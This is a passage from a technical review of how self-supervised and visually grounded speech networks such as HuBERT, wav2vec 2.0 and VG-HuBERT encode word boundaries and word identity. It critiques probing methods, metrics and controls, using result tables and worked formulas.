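Harwath and Glass also tested whether the later layers rely on the peaks. They kept only the frames at peaks, about one in twelve, set the rest to zero, and retrained just the bias values of the next layer. The correct match was among the top ten results in 35.1 per cent of searches, down from 62.9 per cent with all frames. Keeping the same number of random or evenly spaced frames gave worse results, as did keeping the frames midway between peaks. Frames at peaks are therefore especially useful to this network. But they also have stronger activations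 than the frames around them, so keeping them preserves more of the layer's output. A fairer comparison would use frames that are equally strong but not near phone boundaries.

### Word boundaries from attention

Like SD-HuBERT, the visually grounded VG-HuBERT has an extra token for the whole utterance. Peng and Harwath (2022), in *Word Discovery in Visually Grounded, Self-Supervised Speech Models*, found that this token's attention falls in separate chunks, often one per word. In their illustrations, they kept the frames with the top 10 per cent of each attention head's weight and treated each unbroken run as a segment. The segments were usually narrower than the words, so Peng and Harwath placed each word boundary midway between two neighbouring segments.

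Peng and Harwath segmented spoken captions into words with a version of HuBERT that had been trained further with pictures, which gave an F1 of 30.8 and an R-value of 44.4. The original HuBERT had an F1 of 16.4 and an R-value of −28.3, and further training on the sound of the captions did not help. They conclude that training with pictures produces the ability to segment words, while masked prediction does not. However, the two networks differed in the signal used to find words as well as in their training. For the picture-trained network, the signal was the attention of a special token. HuBERT has no such token, so they added up the attention that each frame receives from all the others.

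Their result also depends on how training began. Resetting the top three layers to random weights before training on pictures raised VG-HuBERT's F1 from 18.6 to 30.8. Even then, 29 per cent of words received no segment of their own. If the network skips a word, the midpoint between its neighbours may fall inside the skipped word. Training on pictures may encourage such skipping. Räsänen describes a 2019 experiment by Havard and colleagues in which an English model trained on pictures attended mainly to nouns and rarely to determiners, adjectives or adpositions. Peng and colleagues later suggested that VG-HuBERT's token finds words by attending to syllable-sized blocks in the hidden states.

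### Word boundaries from peaks

Pasad and colleagues applied their peak detector to both HuBERT and VG-HuBERT, which makes the comparison fairer. The table gives results on the Buckeye test set of English conversation.

| Network and method | Precision | Recall | F1 | R-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, layer 7, peaks | 27.0 | 47.2 | 34.3 | 8.9 |
| WavLM, layer 8, peaks | 31.9 | 45.7 | 37.6 | 30.7 |
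| HuBERT, layer 9, peaks | 33.8 | 46.6 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| VG-HuBERT, layer 10, peaks | 36.0 | 47.6 | 41.0 | 39.5 |
| VG-HuBERT, attention | 36.2 | 32.2 | 34.1 | 45.6 |

With the same detector, VG-HuBERT's F1 is only 1.8 points higher than HuBERT's. Masked prediction alone evidently produces hidden states that change at many word boundaries. The large gap that Peng and Harwath measured was mostly a difference in attention patterns.

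F1 and the R-value rank HuBERT's peaks and VG-HuBERT's attention in opposite orders. For HuBERT,

OS = 0.466/0.338 − 1 = 0.379

r₁ = √(0.534² + 0.379²) = 0.655

r₂ = (0.466 − 1 − 0.379)/√2 = −0.645

R = 1 − (0.655 + 0.645)/2 = 0.35

For the attention method, OS is −0.110, r₁ is 0.687 and r₂ is −0.401, so R is 0.456. Per 100 true boundaries, HuBERT's peaks give 138 predictions (47 right, 91 wrong), and the attention method gives 89 (32 right, 57 wrong). HuBERT has the higher F1 because it finds more boundaries, while the attention method has the higher R-value because it raises fewer false alarms. Neither ranking shows that one network represents words better. The last two rows of the table come from the same kind of network, and F1 and the R-value rank them in opposite orders too.

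### How well a detector can do without words

To put these scores in perspective, suppose that words last 300 milliseconds and contain 3 phones and 1.4 syllables on average (these figures are invented). Suppose also that every word boundary is both a phone boundary and a syllable boundary. The strategies below use no knowledge of words.

| Predicted boundaries | Precision | Recall | F1 | R-value |
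|---|---|---|---|---|
| One every 40 ms | 13 | 100 | 24 | −455 |
| One every 300 ms | 13 | 13 | 13 | 26 |
| Almost none | 13 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Every phone boundary | 33 | 100 | 50 | −71 |
| Every syllable boundary | 71 | 100 | 83 | 66 |

Evenly spaced guesses do much worse on words than on phones, because word boundaries are farther apart. A detector can get an R-value near 30 by predicting almost no boundaries. On Buckeye, WavLM's peaks score barely above that level, and those of wav2vec 2.0 score well below it. Both models' F1 scores are clearly better than evenly spaced guesses would get. Both metrics are needed to see that these detectors find real boundaries but predict far too many.

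The bottom two rows are a more serious problem for claims about words, because a perfect phone detector would have a higher F1 than any network in the Buckeye table, and a perfect syllable detector would beat them all on both scores. Even choosing 47 per cent of the true phone boundaries at random would give an F1 of 39, the same as HuBERT's. HuBERT's peaks are far from a perfect match for phone boundaries, so its word score probably reflects some preference for the edges of words or syllables. Distinguishing a preference for word edges from one for syllable edges requires a further test.

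*Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory* (2026) describes a test of whether RoSeg, a detector that uses HuBERT's ninth layer, tracks words or syllables. The test scores words with different numbers of syllables separately and compares the predictions with both syllable and word boundaries. A detector that tracks words should leave the syllable boundaries inside long words unmarked.

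### Phone sequences that give words away

Some phone sequences are common inside words, while others occur mostly across word boundaries. No English word begins with the [ŋ] of "long", and hardly any ends with [h], so the [ŋh] in "long hair" suggests a boundary between the two. A detector can use such patterns without representing any particular word.

The effect also appears in text. *Blind phoneme segmentation* describes a 1990 experiment in which Jeffrey Elman trained a recurrent network to predict the next letter. Its errors tended to be larger at the start of a word than in the middle, because the first letters of a word narrow down the rest. Masked prediction may have a similar effect on speech networks. If hidden states change most where the next phone is hard to predict, the peaks will tend to fall at word boundaries.

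A trained classifier can learn these patterns directly from its labels. *Back to Supervision* (Carnemolla, Calcagno and colleagues, 2024) reports that a supervised detector with a HuBERT encoder reached an F1 of 84.3 for word boundaries on Buckeye, about twice the best score from peaks. The detector may have learned which phone sequences span words, how common short words sound, or both. Its F1 fell to 74.4 on TIMIT, which it was not trained on.

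A useful control would be to train the same classifier on the phone labels alone, with the same amount of context. Only an improvement over this control could be evidence that the hidden states encode more than the phones. Even that improvement might come from acoustic information, because a short stretch of the spectrogram also helps to distinguish word boundaries from syllable boundaries. A stricter approach is to remove the phoneme information from the hidden states before testing for words.

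### How labels enter a training-free method

Pasad and colleagues' detector has no trained weights, but they used labelled data to choose its settings and the best layer. They tried many combinations of distance measure, smoothing window width and prominence threshold on about 2,000 labelled LibriSpeech utterances and kept the one with the best F1 for word boundaries.

These choices give the detector information about words. A higher threshold or wider smoothing leaves fewer peaks, so using labels to choose the settings in effect sets the number of boundaries per second. With other settings, the same curve could detect phones or syllables. Choosing the settings by F1 also encourages extra boundaries, as Pasad and colleagues acknowledge. When they moved from audiobooks to the conversations in Buckeye, more than half the layers of the large WavLM did drastically worse, possibly because the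 settings did not transfer.

Other methods also use labels or prior knowledge. Peng and Harwath used labelled captions to choose the layer and attention threshold separately for each group of scores. *Unsupervised Word Discovery* (2024) tuned the smoothing and threshold of a peak detector on development data. *Towards Unsupervised Speech Recognition Without Pronunciation Models* (2024) describes GradSeg, which trains a small regression to separate frames where the hidden states barely change from all other frames. GradSeg needs no boundary labels, but the user has to specify the average word length.

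A few settings can encode far less than a classifier with millions of weights, so these results are still better evidence about the hidden states. For a fair comparison, researchers should tune the detector just as thoroughly on the spectrogram and on an untrained network. They can then test each version on another corpus or language without changing its settings.

### Giving a network the boundaries

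Havard, Besacier and Chevrot (2020), in *Catplayinginthesnow*, approached the problem from the other direction. They gave a visually grounded network the boundaries and measured whether it got better at finding the right picture. Its design was much like that of the network that Alishahi and colleagues probed. At each boundary, one of the five recurrent layers reset its memory, so no information passed from one segment to the next within that layer:

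hₜ = f(h₀, xₜ) if frame t − 1 ended a segment, and f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ) otherwise

The layer passed on either every frame or only the last vector of each segment, depending on the version. As a control, Havard and colleagues shuffled the boundary positions. The table shows how often the correct picture ranked first for captions recorded by people when the layer passed on only the last vector. Each result is from the best layer for that kind of segment.

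| Boundaries | Correct picture ranked first |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3% |
| Phones | 4.9% |
| Syllables, divided within words | 5.3% |
| Words | 5.4% |
| Phones and words, in two layers | 8.2% |
| Phones, syllables and words, in three layers | 9.6% |

Shuffling the word boundaries in the same layer lowered the score from 5.4 to 3.4 per cent. But when the layer passed on every frame, true and shuffled boundaries gave similar results in nearly all cases, so the reset alone was of little use. The network benefited from compressing each real unit into one vector, even though doing this for words removed about 95 per cent of the vectors.

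The gain from word boundaries alone is small, and it is the best result from many combinations of layer and unit. The gains from combining levels are more convincing, because all the three-level networks scored at least 7.8 per cent. Results on synthetic speech were less clear, because some networks with shuffled boundaries also beat the baseline. Shortening the sequence may therefore sometimes help regardless of where it is cut.

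The large gains from supplying the boundaries suggest that the original network had not already divided speech into these units and made full use of them. Its hidden states may still contain boundary information that the later layers could not use well. Havard and colleagues supplied the boundaries during testing as well as training, so the improved networks did not have to find the boundaries themselves.

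## Testing for word identity

A probe may be able to name words even if the network doesn't represent them as words. "Cat" is both a sequence of sounds, /kæt/, and a noun for a furry animal. Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, point out that a probe could name most words from a network that represents only phonemes, since few words share all their phonemes with another. As with syllables, the probe would only have to recognise the mixture of phones in the averaged hidden states.

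Probes for a word's properties have the same weakness, because a probe that recognises "cat" by its sound can also learn that "cat" is a noun. It is hard to tell whether the network represents the word as a unit or only its *form*, meaning its phonemes in order.

### Words inside an utterance

Early tests on visually grounded networks tried to detect words in a single vector for a whole caption. Chrupała, Gelderloos and Alishahi (2017), in *Representations of language in a model of visually grounded speech signal*, gave a small neural classifier the caption's vector and the averaged MFCCs of one synthesised word. The classifier had to decide whether the caption contained the word. Each word appeared equally often in positive and negative examples, so favouring common words did not help, and chance accuracy was 50 per cent. The best layer gave 65 per cent accuracy for captions read by people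 and 79 per cent for synthetic ones. Because the classifier received the target word as sound, it may have matched one sound to another, which would be easier with synthetic captions.

In *Language learning using Speech to Image retrieval*, Merkx, Frank and Ernestus (2019) used a linear classifier to predict which of 460 words, mostly nouns and verbs, occurred in a caption. The classifier received only the caption's vector, not the sound of the target word. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing.

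| Network's input | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Utterance vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFCCs | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Bottleneck features | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

The bottleneck features came from another network trained to classify parts of phonemes in eleven languages other than English. Using these features as input made words easier to detect at every layer, as we would expect if detecting words depends largely on information about phonemes. The input scores are probably too low to be a fair baseline, because Merkx and colleagues passed the input through an untrained recurrent layer before averaging it, and averages of random recurrent activations retain little information about an utterance.

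Chrupała and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish 34 pairs of words that sound the same, such as "sale" and "sail", using a vector for the whole caption. On average, this became easier in higher layers. But a caption with "sail" probably also mentions a boat. The upper layers evidently encode what a caption is about, which does not require separate representations of "sail" and "sale". The classifier failed completely on "peaking" and "peeking", because nearly every "peaking" in the captions was a misspelling of "peeking".

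### Words on their own

Other researchers tested visually grounded networks without a classifier. In *Word Recognition, Competition, and Activation in a Model of Visually Grounded Speech*, Havard, Chevrot and Besacier (2019) played 80 synthesised words, one at a time, to a network trained only with whole captions. They checked whether the ten pictures closest to each word showed the right object. For 40 of the words, at least eight of the ten pictures did. This is better evidence that a network recognises words than a probe's accuracy is, because the network itself has to connect the sound with the object.

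Havard and colleagues then shortened the words, which psychologists call gating. Cutting frames from the end had little effect at first, but cutting them from the beginning quickly ruined the results. The network found ten pictures of giraffes from the first two phonemes of "giraffe", but none from the word without its first phoneme. It therefore does not respond to a word's rough overall sound.

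The unit the network has learned may still be shorter than the word. Havard and colleagues caution that it could be only the start of "giraffe" rather than the whole word. The network found baseball bats from "bat" alone, and fire hydrants from "hydrant". Havard and colleagues attribute this to the small vocabulary of the captions, in which few words overlap in form, so the network can often identify a word before it ends.

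They also measured how similar the vector for the shortened word became to the vector for the full word as they added frames. In the trained network, the similarity rose in sudden steps, 1.35 per word on average, compared with 0.1 in an untrained network. For "giraffe", the similarity jumped at the transition to the /æ/ and then hardly changed.

Natural speech was harder to recognise. *Learning to Recognise Words using Visually Grounded Speech* (Scholten, Merkx and Scharenborg, 2020) tested 50 instances of each of 49 words, cut from captions read by people. On average, 4.4 of the ten pictures were right. When the researchers added one phoneme at a time, the largest improvement came once the network had received 30 to 40 per cent of the word. Words were harder to recognise when many others began with the same phonemes, as they are for human listeners. Any system that identifies words from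 left to right by their phonemes would show this effect, so it is mainly evidence about word form.

*Modelling word learning and recognition using visually grounded speech* (Merkx, Scholten and colleagues, 2022) added stronger baselines. Two new speakers recorded 50 nouns and 50 verbs in isolation, and annotators marked which of 1,000 test pictures showed each word's object or action. The table gives the share of the top ten pictures that were correct, averaged over 20 trained networks. The last column gives the same score for a strategy that ignores the word and always returns the ten pictures with the most target objects or actions.

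| Words | Trained | Untrained | Same ten pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular nouns | 0.519 | 0.137 | 0.278 |
| Plural nouns | 0.479 | 0.140 | 0.267 |
| Verbs, as in "jump" | 0.185 | 0.082 | 0.188 |
| Verbs, as in "jumping" | 0.246 | 0.083 | 0.188 |

The networks clearly recognised nouns. For verbs in their basic form, they did twice as well as untrained networks but no better than the fixed-picture baseline, so comparing them only with untrained networks would have overstated how well they recognised verbs. The networks also learned to distinguish singular from plural nouns, which requires linking a small difference in sound to the number of objects in a picture.

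### Word identity in ten self-supervised models

Networks trained on sound alone can't be tested on retrieving pictures, so researchers look for word identity in the hidden states. Pasad and colleagues took about 7,000 instances of 500 words and used canonical correlation analysis to measure how strongly each layer of ten models correlated with word identity. The models reached similar correlations.

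They then tested how easily this information could be used in a simple comparison, which judged whether two recorded words were the same word from the distance between their hidden states. When they averaged the frames and used cosine distance, the best model did far better than the worst. Matching the frames with dynamic time warping improved the results for every model they tried it on and narrowed the gap.

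Training a small recurrent network on about 10,000 word recordings from telephone conversations narrowed the gap further. The score is average precision, which is 1 if every matching pair is closer together than every mismatched pair.

| Input to the recurrent network | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Log mel features | 0.84 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.93 |
| HuBERT | 0.94 |
| WavLM | 0.95 |
| WavLM, large version | 0.98 |

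Pasad and colleagues conclude that some models, such as wav2vec 2.0, spread word information across frames in a way that averaging obscures. The near-perfect scores are weaker evidence that the models represent words as units. The recurrent network learned from the phone sequence of each word, so it was trained to detect the word's form, and it already did fairly well on plain log mel features.

Information about word identity was concentrated near the middle of the word. A single central frame correlated with identity as strongly as the average of the whole word. That frame usually falls within one phone, so it must contain information from elsewhere in the word. In the smaller versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, the second quarter of the word was better than the whole for telling words apart.

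A network that represented only phones and their neighbours could produce the same pattern. The middle frame of "cat" could encode all three of its phonemes, while a frame at the edge of the word would encode part of a neighbouring word.

Pasad and colleagues also found that the networks' representations of words correlate with descriptions of the words' grammar and meaning. Their grammatical description of "light", for example, is 0.52 noun and 0.41 adjective, which are the shares of its uses in a tagged corpus. Every recording of "light" has the same description, so a network that recognises only the word's form could produce the correlation, unless the test uses words absent from training.

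### What a word probe picks up

Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models*, examined which information is most useful for telling words apart. They trained a linear map W on each layer of wav2vec 2.0, with z = Wh for a hidden state h, to minimise

L = max[0, m + d(z, z⁺) − d(z, z⁻)]

where d is cosine distance and m is a margin. The vector z⁺ comes from another recording of the same word, and z⁻ from a different word. The map thus keeps what distinguishes words and discards much of the rest.

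They tested the result with analogies. If the map represents the step from "shirt" to "shirts" consistently, then

shirts − shirt + cheese ≈ cheeses

The test ranked all 334,008 recorded words by their distance from the predicted vector to find the rank of the correct word. Random pairs gave an average rank of about 94,000. In the eighth layer, the correct plural ranked near the top.

The step depended little on grammar. The difference between "daughter" and "daughters" also led from "own" to "owns", although "daughters" is a plural and "owns" is a verb form. It even worked for unrelated words such as "though" and "those". With such pairs, the average rank for nouns rose only from 1 to 8.4, compared with a rise from 6.7 to 76 in the original hidden states. The hidden states were therefore more sensitive to grammar than the map trained to distinguish words.

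The result depended on an English sound pattern, in which the ending "-s" is pronounced [z] after a voiced sound, as in "dogs", and [s] after a voiceless one, as in "cats". Adding the difference between "lip" and "lips" to "bay" led to "bays", which fits the pattern, rather than "base", which does not. In most of the 35 such cases, the prediction always favoured the word that fits.

Gauthier and colleagues ran their main tests on the recordings used to train the map. They report similar results on held-out speech, but that set is so small that only one suitable plural, "hearts", occurs in it at least five times. They also studied only one set of English endings. Within those limits, the experiment suggests that a probe trained to identify words relies heavily on regularities of sound.

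### Subtracting the phonemes

Huo and Dunbar tried to remove the phonemes first and then test for words. They applied residualisation, the strict control for syllable probes, to single frames. After standardising the hidden states, they subtracted what a regression predicted from each frame's phoneme label:

rₜ = hₜ − B yₜ

hₜ is the hidden state and yₜ is a vector with a 1 for the frame's label and zeros elsewhere. The matrix B minimises the squared error plus a small penalty on large weights. Each column of B is therefore close to the average hidden state for one label, and the residual rₜ is hₜ minus that average.

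They repeated this with longer labels. For a frame in the vowel of "cat", the phoneme is /æ/, the diphones (pairs of phonemes) are /kæ/ and /æt/, and the triphone is /kæt/. Here the triphone is the whole word, so subtracting its average could remove the word along with its phonemes. They therefore fitted the regression without frames whose label contained the complete word.

Huo and Dunbar used the development set of LibriSpeech and the smaller versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. They trained a linear probe to identify the word at each frame, without averaging, from a set of 8,217 words. They also trained a phoneme probe to check the subtraction. The table gives its accuracy on HuBERT. Always choosing the most common phoneme would give an accuracy of 0.12.

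| HuBERT layer | Original | Phonemes subtracted | Subtracted without standardising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional | 0.46 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Transformer 1 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Transformer 6 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Transformer 9 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Transformer 12 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.82 |

Word accuracy, by contrast, was low in the last convolutional layer and peaked at somewhat more than 90 per cent, in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0. Subtracting phonemes did not change this pattern. Subtracting diphones lowered accuracy slightly more than subtracting phonemes did, mainly in the earlier layers.

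Subtracting triphones lowered accuracy substantially in most layers. Accuracy fell less in the layers with the highest word scores, though it still dropped there for words of three to six phonemes. It remained well above the 50.3 per cent obtained by always choosing the most common word for each triphone. Huo and Dunbar conclude that these layers encode words partly independently of local phonemes. On their account, the network gathers information from the context and makes the word identifiable at any frame within the word.

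### Did the subtraction work?

A weakness of the subtraction is that the vector it removes depends on the correct label, so the residual can carry information about the label that the original hidden state lacked. In HuBERT's convolutional layer, for example, phoneme accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.78 after Huo and Dunbar applied the subtraction meant to remove phoneme information.

A linear probe should not be able to do this if the regression subtracts the exact averages. The residuals of every phoneme would then average zero. For a logistic-regression probe with zero weights and biases that match the phoneme frequencies, the gradient for phoneme k would be

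p_k Σᵢ rᵢ − Σ_{i in k} rᵢ = 0

where p_k is the share of frames with phoneme k. The loss has no other low points, so the best probe would always name the most common phoneme. Any higher score, at least on the frames used for fitting, means that the subtracted vectors missed the true averages.

Even a tiny regression error can help a probe distinguish phonemes. Suppose that one dimension is almost exactly 5 in every frame and so carries no information about phonemes. If the regression predicts 4.99 for /s/ and 4.95 for a rarer phoneme, the residuals are 0.01 and 0.05, and a probe can tell the two apart perfectly. Standardising first makes such errors less likely by centring every dimension on zero. Huo and Dunbar themselves suggest that scores are high without standardising because the hidden states of different phonemes are distributed differently.

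In the Transformer layers, the main cause was the frames that Huo and Dunbar left out. Some words, such as "a", consist of one phoneme, so the regression never used them. When they included these frames, phoneme accuracy fell below 0.16 in layers 1 to 10 of both networks.

Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022), in *Confound-leakage*, documented the same danger outside speech networks. They used 6,016 measurements of people's speech to predict which of them had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Subtracting from each measurement the value that a regression predicted from the person's depression score raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.71 to 0.91. When they first shuffled the measurements, so that they held no information about the diagnosis, the area after subtraction was still 0.84. The subtraction had put information about depression into the measurements, which helped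 predict the diagnosis because depression often accompanies ADHD.

Their evidence comes from non-linear classifiers, and they expect linear ones to be less able to exploit such traces. They recommend fitting the regression on the training data alone and repeating the analysis with shuffled features. In the speech experiment, the shuffling test would mean shuffling the hidden states among frames, subtracting the label averages as before, and checking whether the word probe still beats chance.

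Leaked phoneme labels probably do not explain Huo and Dunbar's main result. The convolutional layer had by far the most phoneme information after the subtraction, yet words remained hard to identify from it. Phoneme accuracy was also nearly the same across the middle layers, while word accuracy varied. A leaked triphone label would help a word probe more, since the triphone alone identifies the word in half of all frames. Huo and Dunbar do not report checking the residuals for triphone labels.

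### Repeated words and wider context

The way the data were split is a more serious concern. Huo and Dunbar used five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the frames and tests on the rest in rotation, but they do not say whether they kept the frames of an utterance together. If they assigned frames at random, nearly every test frame had neighbours from the same spoken word in the training set. The probe has about 6.3 million weights (768 × 8,217), so it could learn the peculiarities of one stretch of a recording and use them to identify a word that occurs only once.

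The scores suggest that this may have happened. The development set contains only about five hours of speech, so many of its 8,217 words must occur just once. If whole utterances were held out, the probe could not name any of these words in the test set, because it would have had no training examples of them. An accuracy above 90 per cent would then be hard to reach, especially for long words, which tend to be rare.

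Subtracting phoneme averages would not remove leakage between training and test frames from the same utterance. Attention mixes the same context into neighbouring frames, which could make them recognisably similar even after the subtraction. The experiment needs to be repeated with separate utterances for training and testing, and scored only on words that occur in both. Running it on an untrained network would also show how much of the score comes from the mixing alone.

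Even if the result survives these checks, the probe could still be using phonemes outside the triphone. Subtracting the average for /æ/ removes little of what a frame encodes about the /k/ before it, because the network represents the two in nearly perpendicular directions. Subtracting triphone averages accounts for the immediate neighbours, but a frame in a long word may also contain traces of phonemes two or more places away, which together could identify the word.

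Huo and Dunbar accept this possibility. They did not subtract longer sequences because most are too rare to average reliably. They argue that training did not require the networks to gather so much context, since a typical masked stretch covers only about three phonemes and the training targets come from single frames without context. The point about targets does not fit HuBERT well, because its second-round targets come from hidden states that already include context.

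### Finding words after the subtraction

Huo and Dunbar also tested whether removing phonemes helps discover words without a word list. They cut the recordings at peaks in HuBERT's ninth layer, using Pasad and colleagues' detector, and grouped the segments into 13,967 clusters. The table gives the results obtained with settings from earlier work. Edit distance is the average difference between the phoneme sequences of two segments in the same cluster, so lower is better. Word F1 counts a word as correct only if both its edges are in the right place.

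| Hidden states | Edit distance | Word F1 | R-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.508 | 0.162 | 0.513 |
| Phonemes subtracted | 0.463 | 0.169 | 0.513 |
| Left diphones subtracted | 0.490 | 0.162 | 0.506 |
| Right diphones subtracted | 0.474 | 0.160 | 0.502 |
| Triphones subtracted | 0.556 | 0.136 | 0.474 |

Subtracting phonemes made the clusters more consistent but hardly affected the boundaries. Edit distance improved by 0.004 to 0.049 across three groups of settings. Subtracting triphones made everything worse. Huo and Dunbar suggest this is because local phoneme sequences help to locate word boundaries.

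Here too, the labels may have contributed something of their own. The difference between two adjacent residuals is

rₜ₊₁ − rₜ = (hₜ₊₁ − hₜ) − (μ_new − μ_old)

where μ_old and μ_new are the averages for the two frames' phonemes. Inside a phoneme, the last term is zero. At a labelled phoneme boundary it changes abruptly, even if the hidden states change gradually. The subtraction can thus add a jump at the boundary, and every word boundary is also a phoneme boundary. The labels and the correct word boundaries came from the same alignment. The nearly unchanged R-value suggests that any such help was small. Huo and Dunbar do not offer this as a practical method, because anyone with aligned phoneme labels already knows most of what word discovery is meant to find.

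### Similar sounds and similar meanings

Another approach is to compare words that sound alike with words that mean the same. If hidden states mainly represented meaning, "dog" would be closer to "puppy" than to "dig". Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this on six self-supervised models. They counted two words as near-homophones if the number of phoneme edits between them was at most 0.4 times the length of the longer word. "Mind" and "mound" differ in one of four phonemes, a ratio of 0.25. Only about one random pair in a thousand is that similar.

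Near-homophones had more similar vectors than synonyms in every layer of every model, and synonyms were more similar than random pairs. Choi and colleagues conclude that the models represent sound more strongly than meaning.

The synonyms were loosely matched, which may have exaggerated the difference. They came from WordNet, a database that groups words by sense. One group contains "learn", "study", "read" and "take", so "study" and "take" counted as synonyms. Most comparisons also used audio slicing, so the network had no context to indicate which sense the speaker intended.

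Huo and Dunbar object to cosine similarity because differences in sound can mask an accurate representation of meaning that occupies only a few dimensions. Choi and colleagues themselves caution against equating distance with information. Their result is good evidence that sound dominates the hidden states, but not that meaning is absent.

Choi and colleagues also compared English words with their equivalents in six other languages. These pairs were more similar than random ones, even in a version of WavLM trained only on English. They suggest that this reflects a limited ability to translate. A simpler explanation is that many equivalents in languages such as Spanish and Italian sound like the English word.

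High scores on tasks that seem to require understanding meaning can be misleading too. Fluent Speech Commands contains 30,000 spoken instructions, each labelled with one of 31 intentions, such as changing the language. Classifiers trained on frozen self-supervised models had identified over 99 per cent of the intentions. Choi and colleagues reached 100 per cent with a decision tree that received only a count of each word in the transcript. The tree had no information about what any word means, so recognising word forms is enough to solve the task.

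## Comparing layers, models and stages of training

Running the same probe on every layer of a network gives a curve of scores. Researchers use these curves to compare layers, networks, and *checkpoints*, which are copies of one network saved at different points in training. The curves show which layer a unit is easiest to extract from and when in training this becomes true.

### Reading a layer curve

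Along one curve, only the layer changes. The labels, recordings and type of probe stay the same, so a rise or fall reflects a difference in the hidden states. We can compare the curves of two networks in the same way if the researchers used the same labels, recordings and probe for both. If the networks have different numbers of layers, position is usually given as a fraction of depth. Roll, Bhalerao and colleagues (2026), in *Categorize Early, Integrate Late*, use three summary measures for a network with L layers above its input layer:

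peak position = (layer with the highest score) / L

peak strength = highest score

peak width = share of layers that score at least 70 per cent of the peak strength

The phoneme accuracies from Huo and Dunbar's 2026 study of word identity show how much such summaries can hide.

| Transformer layer | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
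| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

HuBERT peaks somewhere in layers 10 to 12, but every layer from the seventh up scores within 0.02 of the peak, so a different sample of speech could easily move it. The peak of wav2vec 2.0 in layer 9 is just as flat. The clear difference between the networks is that wav2vec 2.0's score drops by 0.10 after layer 10. Peak width does not show this drop, because all twelve Transformer layers of both networks score more than 70 per cent of their network's peak.

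Peak accuracies for different units can't be compared directly. In the same study, word accuracy peaked above 0.90 and phoneme accuracy at 0.87, but the two probes had different numbers of labels and different chance levels, so these figures don't show that HuBERT encodes words better than phonemes. It makes more sense to compare where the two curves peak, provided that neither peak is flat.

### Nine levels of structure in Dutch

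De Heer Kloots and colleagues compared more levels of linguistic structure in the same networks than earlier studies had. They trained two copies each of wav2vec 2.0, first-round HuBERT and second-round HuBERT, starting each copy from different random weights. All six networks had twelve Transformer layers and were trained on 831 hours of Dutch: 537 hours from a corpus that includes conversations, interviews and news, 211 hours of audiobooks, and 83 hours of short sentences read aloud. The main comparison used checkpoints after 100,000 updates.

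| Level | Measurement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustics | Match with distances between MFCCs | Correlation |
| Phones | Separation of 37 phones | Silhouette |
| Syllable types | Separation of 20 types, such as CVC | Silhouette |
| Syllable forms | Separation of 100 syllables | Silhouette |
| Word forms | Separation of 250 words | Silhouette |
| Homophones | Separation of words that sound the same | ABX accuracy |
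| Word meaning | Match with distances between word vectors learned from text | Correlation |
| Parts of speech | Separation of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Silhouette |
| Sentence structure | Recovery of grammatical links between words | Share of links correct |

In wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT, information about acoustics, phones and syllables peaked in that order across the earlier layers. Most information about words and syntax was concentrated in layer 7, so form, meaning and grammar peaked together, although grammar is more abstract than form. De Heer Kloots and colleagues conclude that the order of the layers mostly reflects how long a stretch of speech each unit covers. The method may have contributed to this result, because the word-level tests all used hidden states averaged over whole words.

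In second-round HuBERT, by contrast, phones, syllables and word forms remained well separated in the last layers, while the more abstract properties peaked earlier and declined in the final layer. Every level except acoustics also reached a higher peak than in first-round HuBERT.

This improvement is surprising because the second-round targets came from layer 6 of the first-round network, a layer that did no better on parts of speech and sentence structure than the baseline network trained on non-speech sounds. Second-round HuBERT thus learned to represent grammatical structure that was barely detectable in the hidden states used to create its targets.

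The homophone and word-meaning tests may partly measure sound. Many of the homophones were singular and plural forms, or present and past forms, which the dictionary transcribes identically but speakers may pronounce slightly differently. The text-based word vectors may also contain information about parts of words, such as shared endings. Scores on both tests are therefore weaker evidence of abstraction than they seem.

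### Why the last layers differ

The usual versions of wav2vec 2.0 use a contrastive loss, while those of HuBERT use a classification loss. Their targets also differ, and HuBERT replaces its targets in the second round of training. The difference in loss or in targets could explain why phoneme scores fall in the last layers of wav2vec 2.0 but not in HuBERT's.

To separate the two explanations, *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (Huo and Dunbar, 2025) built a HuBERT with the contrastive loss of wav2vec 2.0. Huo and Dunbar trained this version and the standard one for two rounds of 250,000 updates each. In the second round, both versions used the same targets, which were clusters of hidden states from the standard first-round network. They used canonical correlation analysis to measure how strongly each layer correlated with phonemes,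 words and speakers.

| Network | Phonemes | Words | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, either loss | Sharp fall after layer 9 | Peak near 0.60 in layers 6–7, then a large fall | Highest in the last layers |
| Second round, either loss | No sharp fall | Peak near 0.66 in layer 9, then a smaller fall | Marked drop in the last layers |
| Third round, standard loss | Like the second round | Higher peak and higher last layers | Further drop in the last layers |

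Changing the loss had no comparable effect. Longer training did not explain the difference either, because a wav2vec 2.0 model trained for 500,000 updates still resembled the first-round networks.

Huo and Dunbar suggest that the last layers convert the network's internal representation into whatever the targets require. First-round targets are clusters of MFCCs, so the last layers have to recover acoustic detail, and their correlation with words and phonemes falls. Second-round targets come from a middle layer that already groups sounds along more linguistic lines, so the last layers can keep that information. Speaker information fades because it does little to help predict the new targets.

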